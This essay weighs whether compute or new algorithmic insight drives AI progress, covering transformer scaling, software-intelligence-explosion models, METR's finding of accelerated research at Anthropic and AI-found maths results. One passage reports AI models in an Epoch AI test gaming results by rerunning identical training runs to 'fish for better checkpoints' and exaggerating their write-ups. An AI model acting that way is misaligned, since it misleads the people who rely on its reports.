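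An improvement can also help less as compute grows. Forethought cites research claiming that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but stops helping when there is enough of it. Forethought suspects that reasoning training helps more at larger scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

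### The compute-paced reading

According to the view that compute sets the pace of AI progress, most measured algorithmic progress appeared only because compute grew. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms gave about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume Moore's law gives over ten years. Developers got the rest of the measured algorithmic progress by using the same few methods with increasing amounts of compute.

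Compute grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, which made compute's share of progress 54%. If 63% of the efficiency gain also needed growing compute, and compute gets the credit for that part, its share rises to about 83%. This is a rough upper figure, since it credits the whole joint effect of compute and algorithms to compute and relies on an uncertain extrapolation. Even so, the order in which compute and algorithms are credited can matter as much as the choice between rival estimates.

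This reading also better explains why progress has been regular. Compute grew fairly steadily, and a few methods whose advantage grows with scale would turn that growth into a smooth rise in measured efficiency. It would be odd if inventions instead arrived at just the rate needed to triple efficiency every year.

### The insight-limited reading

The same numbers also support a very different view, that compute was useful because someone had found an architecture that could exploit it. With LSTMs, matching what the compute of 2023 achieved would have taken about 350 times as much compute. A training run that cost $5 million would have cost about $1.8 billion with LSTMs, and in 2020 probably nobody would have paid for it.

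Progress also came in rare steps. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements between a few major changes, and suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. Liu and Gore (2026) offer a theoretical reason to expect this pattern in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper. They argue that basic features shared by today's language models fix the exponents of their scaling laws, whatever the details of the data or architecture. Ordinary improvements would then shift the curve without making it steeper, which would require a different class of model. The argument is far from settled, but it fits the nearly equal slopes of the retro and modern transformers.

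The transformer arrived as late as 2017 mainly because nobody had thought of the design sooner, and a shortage of compute can't easily explain the delay. The LSTM needed less than a fiftieth of the compute that went into AlexNet in 2012 to reach 5.3 nats, where the transformer already had its eightfold advantage. Researchers in 2012 could have run the comparison on a couple of graphics cards if they had thought of the design. They might not have cared about the result, since both models were nearly useless at that size. They also lacked much of the practical knowledge that goes into training a transformer today.

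If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a 352-fold gain is worth a little over four years of growth. That is a long delay in this field, and it would lengthen as the gain grew, but more money and chips could in principle have made it up. The history therefore doesn't support the strongest insight-limited claim, that the right idea can matter more than any amount of hardware. It also doesn't support a compute-paced view in which the choice of method hardly matters, because the transformer set how steeply performance improved as developers added compute, even though the amount of compute determined how far along that curve they got.

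### What would separate the two readings

The most useful experiment would repeat the LSTM comparison at larger scale, with careful tuning at every size. Runs of 10^20 FLOP would shorten the extrapolation from five orders of magnitude to two, and each would need only a thousandth of the compute used for Marin's largest Delphi model. If the LSTM's curve flattened, the transformer would look less like a multiplier on compute and more like a requirement for further progress. If better tuning made the slopes match, that would remove the main evidence for both readings.

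Researchers could also measure progress against a fixed recent method instead of an LSTM, and see what happens when the growth of compute changes. If compute sets the pace, measured efficiency gains should slow soon after compute growth does. If progress is limited by insights, the gains should come in irregular steps largely unrelated to the size of the largest training runs. Ho observed in early 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is evidence against scale dependence as a complete explanation, but he thinks better data is the more likely cause, which gives little support to the idea that progress depends on rare architectural insights.

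A third test is how much compute a new idea needs before its benefit is visible. Of the two big changes in the Gundlach study, the transformer was already well ahead on tiny models, while the Chinchilla correction gave almost no benefit until runs passed about 10^20 FLOP, so developers had little reason to look for it before then. If the next method whose advantage grows with compute is clearly better on just a few chips, as the transformer was, it will be hard to argue that researchers had been waiting for compute.

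## Whether better algorithms can be found without more compute

Even if a method works on a few chips, finding it may take hundreds of failed attempts, and each attempt uses compute. New algorithms might therefore arrive only as compute grows. This discovery claim matters most if AI systems do the research, because a company could then add researchers much faster than it could add chips.

### How compute enters research

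Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a neural network will help. They train models with and without it, usually small ones of several sizes, and compare the results. If the change seems to help, they try it on a larger model. Many ideas fail at one of these stages.

More compute allows more experiments or larger ones. Suppose a company has ten times as much compute for experiments as for its final training run. It can test 1,000 ideas if each needs a run 1% of the final size, but only 100 if each needs a run 10% of the final size. An idea that helps only at large scale therefore takes a lot of compute to confirm.

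Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion compute budget for 2024 on research and development, mostly for experiments and unreleased models. GPT-4.5's training run would be only 8% of the $5 billion. OpenAI evidently thinks experiments are worth a lot of money, but its budget doesn't show how much slower its researchers would be with half as many chips.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the gains from better algorithms and better hardware in SAT logic puzzles, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (planning and scheduling) and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and the improvements came fairly smoothly from year to year.

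Hanson thought this similarity needed an explanation, since different people design chips and algorithms. He suggested that better hardware was leading to better algorithms, because cheaper computing lets people explore methods that used to cost too much to try. This gives computation a larger role in innovation than he had allowed in 2011. Grace's figures aren't enough to confirm his explanation, though. When a field attracts money, people in it can buy machines and hire mathematicians, so hardware and algorithms would improve together even if neither depended on the other. The match is also fairly loose, since the ratio could be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

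### What past discoveries needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute went into developing each one. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

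Among the innovations that took significant compute, the amount required doubled every year. The largest training runs grew faster, so these discoveries needed a shrinking fraction of a leading company's compute. Researchers also tend to use whatever compute they have, so a large experiment doesn't prove that a smaller one would have failed. However, Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major invention, so half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress.

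The transformer took little compute to develop by these standards. Its inventors at Google trained their largest version for three and a half days on eight chips. The Chinchilla correction better supports the claim that finding better algorithms requires more compute, since it made little difference until training runs were large. But Porian and colleagues later arrived at the same rule with small models by tuning the settings more carefully. More careful work could have replaced some of the compute, although already knowing the answer surely helped them.

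Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab called an advance compute-independent if its benefit appears at small scale and continues or grows at larger scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, until there is plenty of compute. Three compute-independent advances together gave a 165-million-parameter model a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson classed the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and credited compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of all the gains to date.

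The 99% figure depends on classifying the transformer as a compute-dependent advance. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already well ahead of the LSTM on tiny models and that its advantage grew with model size. That fits Josephson's own definition of a compute-independent advance. He says nearly all the compute-dependent advances his team could find were the transformer and some of its derivatives, so reclassifying it would reverse most of the result.

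His example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a transformer's attention step needs, is more convincing. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became obvious only when models grew. Even here, someone published the idea before there was much use for it, so compute determined only when people recognised its value.

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 forecast built on Cotra's, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a fair reply, but it leaves him with a weaker claim than he started with: experiments have to grow along with the largest models, while staying much smaller.

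Forethought explains why bigger experiments might help even when they aren't necessary. A new method has to beat an old one whose settings people have tuned for years, and the first attempt at it is usually clumsy. If the method's advantage grows with compute, a large enough experiment can reveal it despite the clumsiness. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might have been only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the improvement would still have been obvious. On this account, growth in compute lowers the skill needed to make a discovery, so a sufficiently good researcher could have made it earlier.

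### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems could do all the work of a company's researchers, and the company's stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. A software intelligence explosion would happen if research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

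Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the two forces with a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Elsewhere, Davidson also describes r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the total effort makes software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient, so the fixed stock of chips now does research 2.8 times as fast. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work as the previous doubling, but at the new speed it takes only 71% as long.

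| r | Software efficiency after total research doubles | Time for the next doubling of research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.71 times as long |

When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r stayed at 1.5 and the first doubling took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. Nothing real improves without limit, so the model has to fail before then, but it could fail after a very large improvement.

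To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the number of human researchers grew. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. In the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

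Counting researchers as the only input makes r look high, because their compute was growing too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold a year, their compute grows 3.6-fold, and algorithmic efficiency triples.

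- If only researchers count as inputs, r is 2.7.
- If compute counts too, the combined input grows 2.2-fold a year, and r is 1.38.
- If AI does the research on fixed chips, better software multiplies only the labour part. The feedback then has a strength of 0.55 × 1.38, or 0.76, which is below 1, so progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson respond to the last step by noting that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the feedback returns to its full strength of 1.38. So the same growth rates can produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether researchers can use the saved compute to run more experiments. They can if they need models of a certain quality, but not if they need runs of a certain size in FLOP, as they would when looking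 for methods that work only at large scale.

### How scale-dependent algorithms affect r

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines another doubt about r. Part of the measured gain from a scale-dependent algorithm appears only because compute keeps growing after its discovery, so that part would be missing if hardware were fixed. An r calculated from the full gain is therefore too high and could lead people to expect an explosion that would never happen.

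Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's, and compute doesn't grow all that much in a year. His example, with made-up numbers, runs as follows:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP.
2. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient.
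4. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company tries the new methods at the old 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times.

Because r depends on growth rates, the gains of 3.3 and 2.5 have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, and going from the larger to the smaller lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, which still predicts an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which predicts a slowdown. Davidson is therefore right to call the change "small" only if r is comfortably above 1 to begin with.

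The size of the correction also depends on how quickly the advantage of the year's new methods grows with scale. r would fall by less than a tenth if that advantage grew as slowly as the one Tian and colleagues measured for mixture-of-experts models, and by about a third if it grew as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Davidson's numbers lie between the two.

He admits that he is guessing how companies measure their progress and asks them to publish the comparison in step 4. If he is right, he has answered the objection for companies' internal figures, such as the rumoured tenfold gains a year, but it still applies to public estimates that use a ten-year-old method as their baseline.

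Step 4 also leaves open whether the company's researchers would have found the 2026 methods without more chips. It corrects for how well those methods work at a smaller scale by testing them with 2025's compute, but the researchers found them using 2026's larger experiments. They might have missed some if the number of chips had stayed fixed.

Forethought points out that scale dependence can also support the case for an explosion. If some methods become useful only beyond a certain amount of compute, the record at smaller scales is weak evidence of what remains to be found at larger ones. AI researchers who start with enough hardware for runs of 10^32 FLOP might find many good algorithms that nobody could have used at 10^27. This is speculative, but it means that past rates of progress could underestimate future rates as well as overestimate them.

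### Experiments, training time and coordination

The argument over a compute bottleneck is largely about whether researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute could replace each other. When they assumed that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the leading models, the same data implied that labour and compute need each other. Under that assumption, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

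Even the second case has a decent reply. As the largest models grew, each near-frontier experiment took more compute, so the number of these experiments that companies could run grew much more slowly than their compute. Algorithms kept improving anyway. If hardware were fixed, the largest models would stop growing too, so the number of experiments companies could run at a given fraction of that size would at least not fall. But the research workforce grew throughout those years, and nobody knows how much progress a much larger workforce could make with the same number of experiments.

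DeepSeek worked with limited compute. Josephson notes that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek made up much of the difference with better methods, although by his account the most important ones work best at large scale. Its success shows that a shortage of chips needn't stop invention. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing, because DeepSeek still had thousands of chips and could read what others had published.

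Training time is a separate obstacle. If each generation of AI takes months to train, each round of feedback takes at least that long, however good the ideas are. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth becomes infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. With rounds of fixed length, growth can still be extremely fast but never becomes infinite. Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten the rounds by using efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of training a bigger model, though each generation would then improve less.

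In a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide a problem, coordinate, and combine their results. Extra chips wouldn't solve this problem, and most models of an intelligence explosion have no term for it.

GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combines several of these considerations in one model. Better AI speeds up AI research in two ways in this model. More capable systems can take over more kinds of research task, and more efficient ones do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they already have. An intelligence explosion on fixed compute requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough,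 but that efficiency is too close to the threshold to say which side it falls on. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations.

The 49% mainly reflects how little anyone knows about the inputs. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, which published estimates put anywhere from 1.6 to 60 times a year, alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the debate depends on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them. An AI company could, for instance, give some of its research teams a tenth of their usual compute and see how much they slow down. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast discussion with Davidson, says that the data that would settle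 these questions is held by AI companies, and argues for making it public.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw some of that data. It spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

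Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main public evidence, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer reduced the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

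*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If METR is right, better research labour alone can speed up progress considerably, which counts against the strict version of the discovery claim.

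But Anthropic's hardware wasn't fixed, and compute has uses other than training. Tadepalli argues that once AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Counting that compute as a separate cause brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In the formula he uses, labour supplies 55% of the joint effect when labour and experimental compute grow in proportion, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so it is weaker evidence than a record of how many chips its researchers used.

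Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Cotra reasons that because training compute grew no faster than before, algorithms had to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. (If compute had been supplying 54% of progress, which is the middle estimate, the figure would be a little over 3.) Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if compute and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Cotra rounds the factor to between 2 and 3, so labour would have to speed up 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own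 speed-up at about twelve times.

If these figures are right, researchers who work ten times as fast produce progress only twice as fast. That is roughly what we would expect at a company limited by compute. But the tenfold figure isn't evidence of a bottleneck, because Cotra got it by assuming that compute matters as much as labour. The staff's estimate doesn't depend on that assumption, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

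METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's concern is a small piece of evidence that ideas still matter, because rivals can already buy chips.

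### Can AI find a new method by itself?

An acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show that AI can do research without people. In October 2026, Epoch AI more directly tested whether it can by asking AI systems to make a discovery that human researchers had recently made (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

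Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. The method seems to have been a copy of earlier ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would sometimes look better by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups exaggerated the results and barely acknowledged earlier work, so a person would have had to check everything.

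Even models that knew the SDPO paper or were given its text scored below the original result, so they were weak at carrying out an idea as well as at having one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the study was under way, had apparently memorised details of SDPO. Astra did best of all the models by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments.

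A second study found a sharper division between engineering and research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both submissions.

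These failures are compatible with METR's findings. Anthropic's researchers can choose the questions and have AI write the code and run the experiments, which could make them much faster even if AI rarely produces good research ideas. The tests also cover only one technique and two papers, and newer models have already surpassed the ones tested.

Public tests of this kind leave out research that needs large training runs. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, one of the bigger efforts, 18 models worked on a small language model in 153 runs, each using eight H200 chips for up to eight days. It reports that Anthropic's internal test of automated research involves optimising a model on an ordinary processor, without AI chips. AI systems that did well at this scale might still struggle to find methods that help only in much larger runs.

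In Epoch AI's test, though, more compute would probably not have helped much. SDPO's advantage was visible at similar training times, so the compute budget was apparently large enough to reveal a good method if the models had found one. The models used part of that budget to repeat runs they had identified as pointless.

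## The case that a major insight is still missing

Someone can accept that compute has driven most recent progress and still doubt that existing methods plus more compute will be enough for human-level AI. The insight-limited view is at its most plausible when it attacks only this sufficiency claim. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People learn from far less data than language models do, so better ways of learning exist.
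2. The huge amounts of compute in past training runs show what the known methods needed. A method nobody has found might need much less.
3. The scaling record comes almost entirely from one family of methods, so it is poor evidence about anything outside that family.
4. Some human abilities, such as learning continually on the job, haven't appeared as developers added compute.
5. Progress towards human-level AI may therefore stall until somebody has the right idea, which could then make much of the hardware unnecessary.

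Language models train on far more language than people hear. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would have heard about 220 million by the age of twenty. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly 5,000 times as much language. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because people also learn by looking at things and handling them, but that experience would have to make up for a great deal of text to close it. The gap doesn't show that a better method would save compute, because a learner could get by on less text by going over each sentence thousands of times.

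Yudkowsky made the point about past training runs in his reply to Cotra's forecast. If nobody had thought of the transformer, for example, people would probably have assumed that language requires as much compute as LSTMs would have needed.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says that forecasters who took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously have a great record on AI capabilities. One of them foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and agents, roughly in that order. But these forecasters earned their impressive record while one kind of method kept working, so we can't use it to predict when that method will stop.

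### Byrnes and the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) takes the boldest position. He thinks language models will never reach human-level AI, whatever developers add to them, and that a method closer to the brain's will reach it with very little compute.

Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns vision, language and everything else. Like Yudkowsky, he also points to the small size of the human genome and the short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees. Yet people with that one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which neuroscientists have not yet worked out.

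He guesses that training such a system would take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took, and ten H100 chips at full speed could finish the training in a little over three weeks. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He expects the method to arrive in "probably 5–25 years". The compute figure is much less well supported than his argument that a better method exists, because it comes from his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the post.

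Byrnes also argues that language models should fall short because they get nearly all their power from imitating human writing. Imitation produces quick results but naturally limits the models to what people already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a model trained without any grammatical text would not do the same.

In a reply under the post, one commenter doubted that the new method would appear so suddenly. People would probably find weaker versions first, combine them with language models, and run them on the largest clusters available. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody would have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. This seems plausible, since attention began as an addition to older networks before the transformer dropped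 the rest of their design. If the missing idea developed the same way, compute would still affect the pace of progress after people found it.

A second commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on models of the brain's deeper structures, suspected that the missing ingredient is in those structures and not in the cortex. On that view, human-level AI will look like a language model with some extra parts attached.

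### Sutton, Sutskever and the return to research

Sutton himself rejects the claim that scaling is sufficient. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview with him and the former student who co-founded the company Oak Lab with him, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants systems that learn continually from their own experience. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model can keep notes about its work but can't learn from that work the way it learned during training.

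One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new material loses what it learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. He and Javed also think the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so any picture of it needs constant updating. For similar reasons, they call synthetic data, which comes from models or simulators, "a big mistake". They are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, while a single H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts.

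None of this contradicts "The Bitter Lesson", which recommended programs that find things out for themselves, whereas a model that imitates human writing takes much of its knowledge from people. Sutton himself disagrees with anyone who cites the essay as evidence that compute is sufficient. His "quarter" is an opinion, though, and he now has a company to promote.

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on both AlexNet and GPT-3, said in late 2025 that the field was returning to an era of research after about five years of scaling. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks Sutskever was in some ways early. Lambert expects AI to become superhuman at engineering large chip clusters within a few years. He also expects it to automate research on the architecture and data of today's class of models in two or three years, but he doesn't expect this to make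 the models very different in nature. If he is right, ideas will matter more because AI will have made everything else in research easier.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the critic Gary Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive betting that researchers will find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. The quotation doesn't fully support the headline, because Altman can expect a large improvement without believing that human-level AI depends on it.

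Evidence from the economy is harder to interpret. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies had made little use of AI outside coding because the models lacked necessary abilities, not because new technology usually spreads slowly. He still expected human-level AI within a decade or two. He was describing the models of a year ago, and both causes can slow adoption at the same time.

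### Would a missing insight change the forecast?

Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models will fall short. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he asks how long the next big idea is likely to take, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. His figures match a simple formula:

chance of the next breakthrough within t years = t / (A + t)

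The formula estimates the wait for the next breakthrough from the number of years since the last one of that size. The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Counting from the start of modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, gives a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within a little over five. Many people who think language models are enough already expect human-level AI to take three to five years, so he sees little comfort in the need for a new paradigm.

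The formula uses only the age of the last breakthrough, and Alexander picked the breakthroughs in hindsight. It also estimates when some idea of a given size will arrive, but that idea may not be the missing one. Still, his dates aren't far from Byrnes's 5 to 25 years, and the two disagree more about what happens next.

Alexander expects scaling to continue from wherever language models stop, and at the same rate. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and now they have the data centres. If progress stalled, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying proposals that already exist. Byrnes expects a new method to have a completely different scaling curve, just as the transformer's curve differed from the LSTM's. Alexander's point about data centres also suggests a jump, since the data centres would be the hardware overhang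 that Yudkowsky described.

A related reply is that past trends already include the effects of past insights. Benchmark scores rose over the years that produced the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and reasoning training. Extending the trend assumes that more such ideas will come, so the need for another one does not by itself imply a slowdown. I think this is a good defence of the forecast, but anyone who makes it has to give up the sufficiency claim.

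Recent progress may also owe little to new insight. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think, while Epoch AI estimated half. If so, the latest item on Alexander's list of breakthroughs is mostly a new way to use compute.

### What would count against each side

Critics complain that the view that a major insight is still missing is unfalsifiable. Sceptics have repeatedly named something language models would never do, seen the models do it a year or two later, and then named something else. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the claim that more compute is enough, because a believer can respond to any failure by saying that the next model needs ten times more compute.

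Byrnes thinks language models will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A model that did so would prove him wrong. His belief in a simple core of intelligence is harder to refute, because failing to find one, even after a long search, wouldn't prove that it doesn't exist.

The two views lead to different expectations:

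| Subject | If existing methods plus compute are enough | If a major insight is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long projects without human help | Models gradually succeed more often as compute grows | Models keep needing people to step in, however much compute they use |
| Learning on the job | Notes and regular retraining are good enough | Systems that keep updating their parameters pull clearly ahead |
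| The first human-level system | It needs one of the largest data centres | On Byrnes's version, a small team could train it on a few chips |
| The years just before it | Models of today's kind do more and more of the world's work | On Byrnes's version, the new method looks unimpressive until the last year or two |

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This fits the sufficiency claim better, because the speedup came without an obvious change of paradigm. But METR measured well-specified tasks, and the sceptics' doubts are mostly about poorly specified ones.

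### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had been unable to solve. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

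For the dispute over insight, the most interesting result came later that month and concerns 3-SAT. This problem asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero, and researchers derived many other results from this exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes it. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a less important factor, it is:

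2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the algorithm beats 2^(cn) whatever the value of c.

People often object to Byrnes that if a much better learning method existed, somebody would have found it. The same reasoning would have failed for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, where a large algorithmic gain existed that nobody suspected. Within days of its discovery, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, so the idea wasn't especially complicated once people knew where to look. It is reasonable to infer that there are other large algorithmic gains nobody suspects.

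The inference is weaker for practical gains. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the unknown constant in the O, the fraction is still about 0.97 for a million variables and about two thirds for 10^30. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the method that practical programs use for such problems. The algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

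OpenAI's October release also included a faster method for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's compute. The number of steps for n-by-n matrices now grows as roughly n^2.25, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows, this would cut the steps by a factor of about three if the overheads were equal. But the earlier record methods had such large overheads that nobody used them, and a better exponent doesn't remove that problem.

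### Whether compute bought the insight

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If this one used a trillion parameters for each token, which is only a guess, writing those tokens took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Failed attempts would add to that, but the discovery itself apparently took little compute once Anthropic had trained the model.

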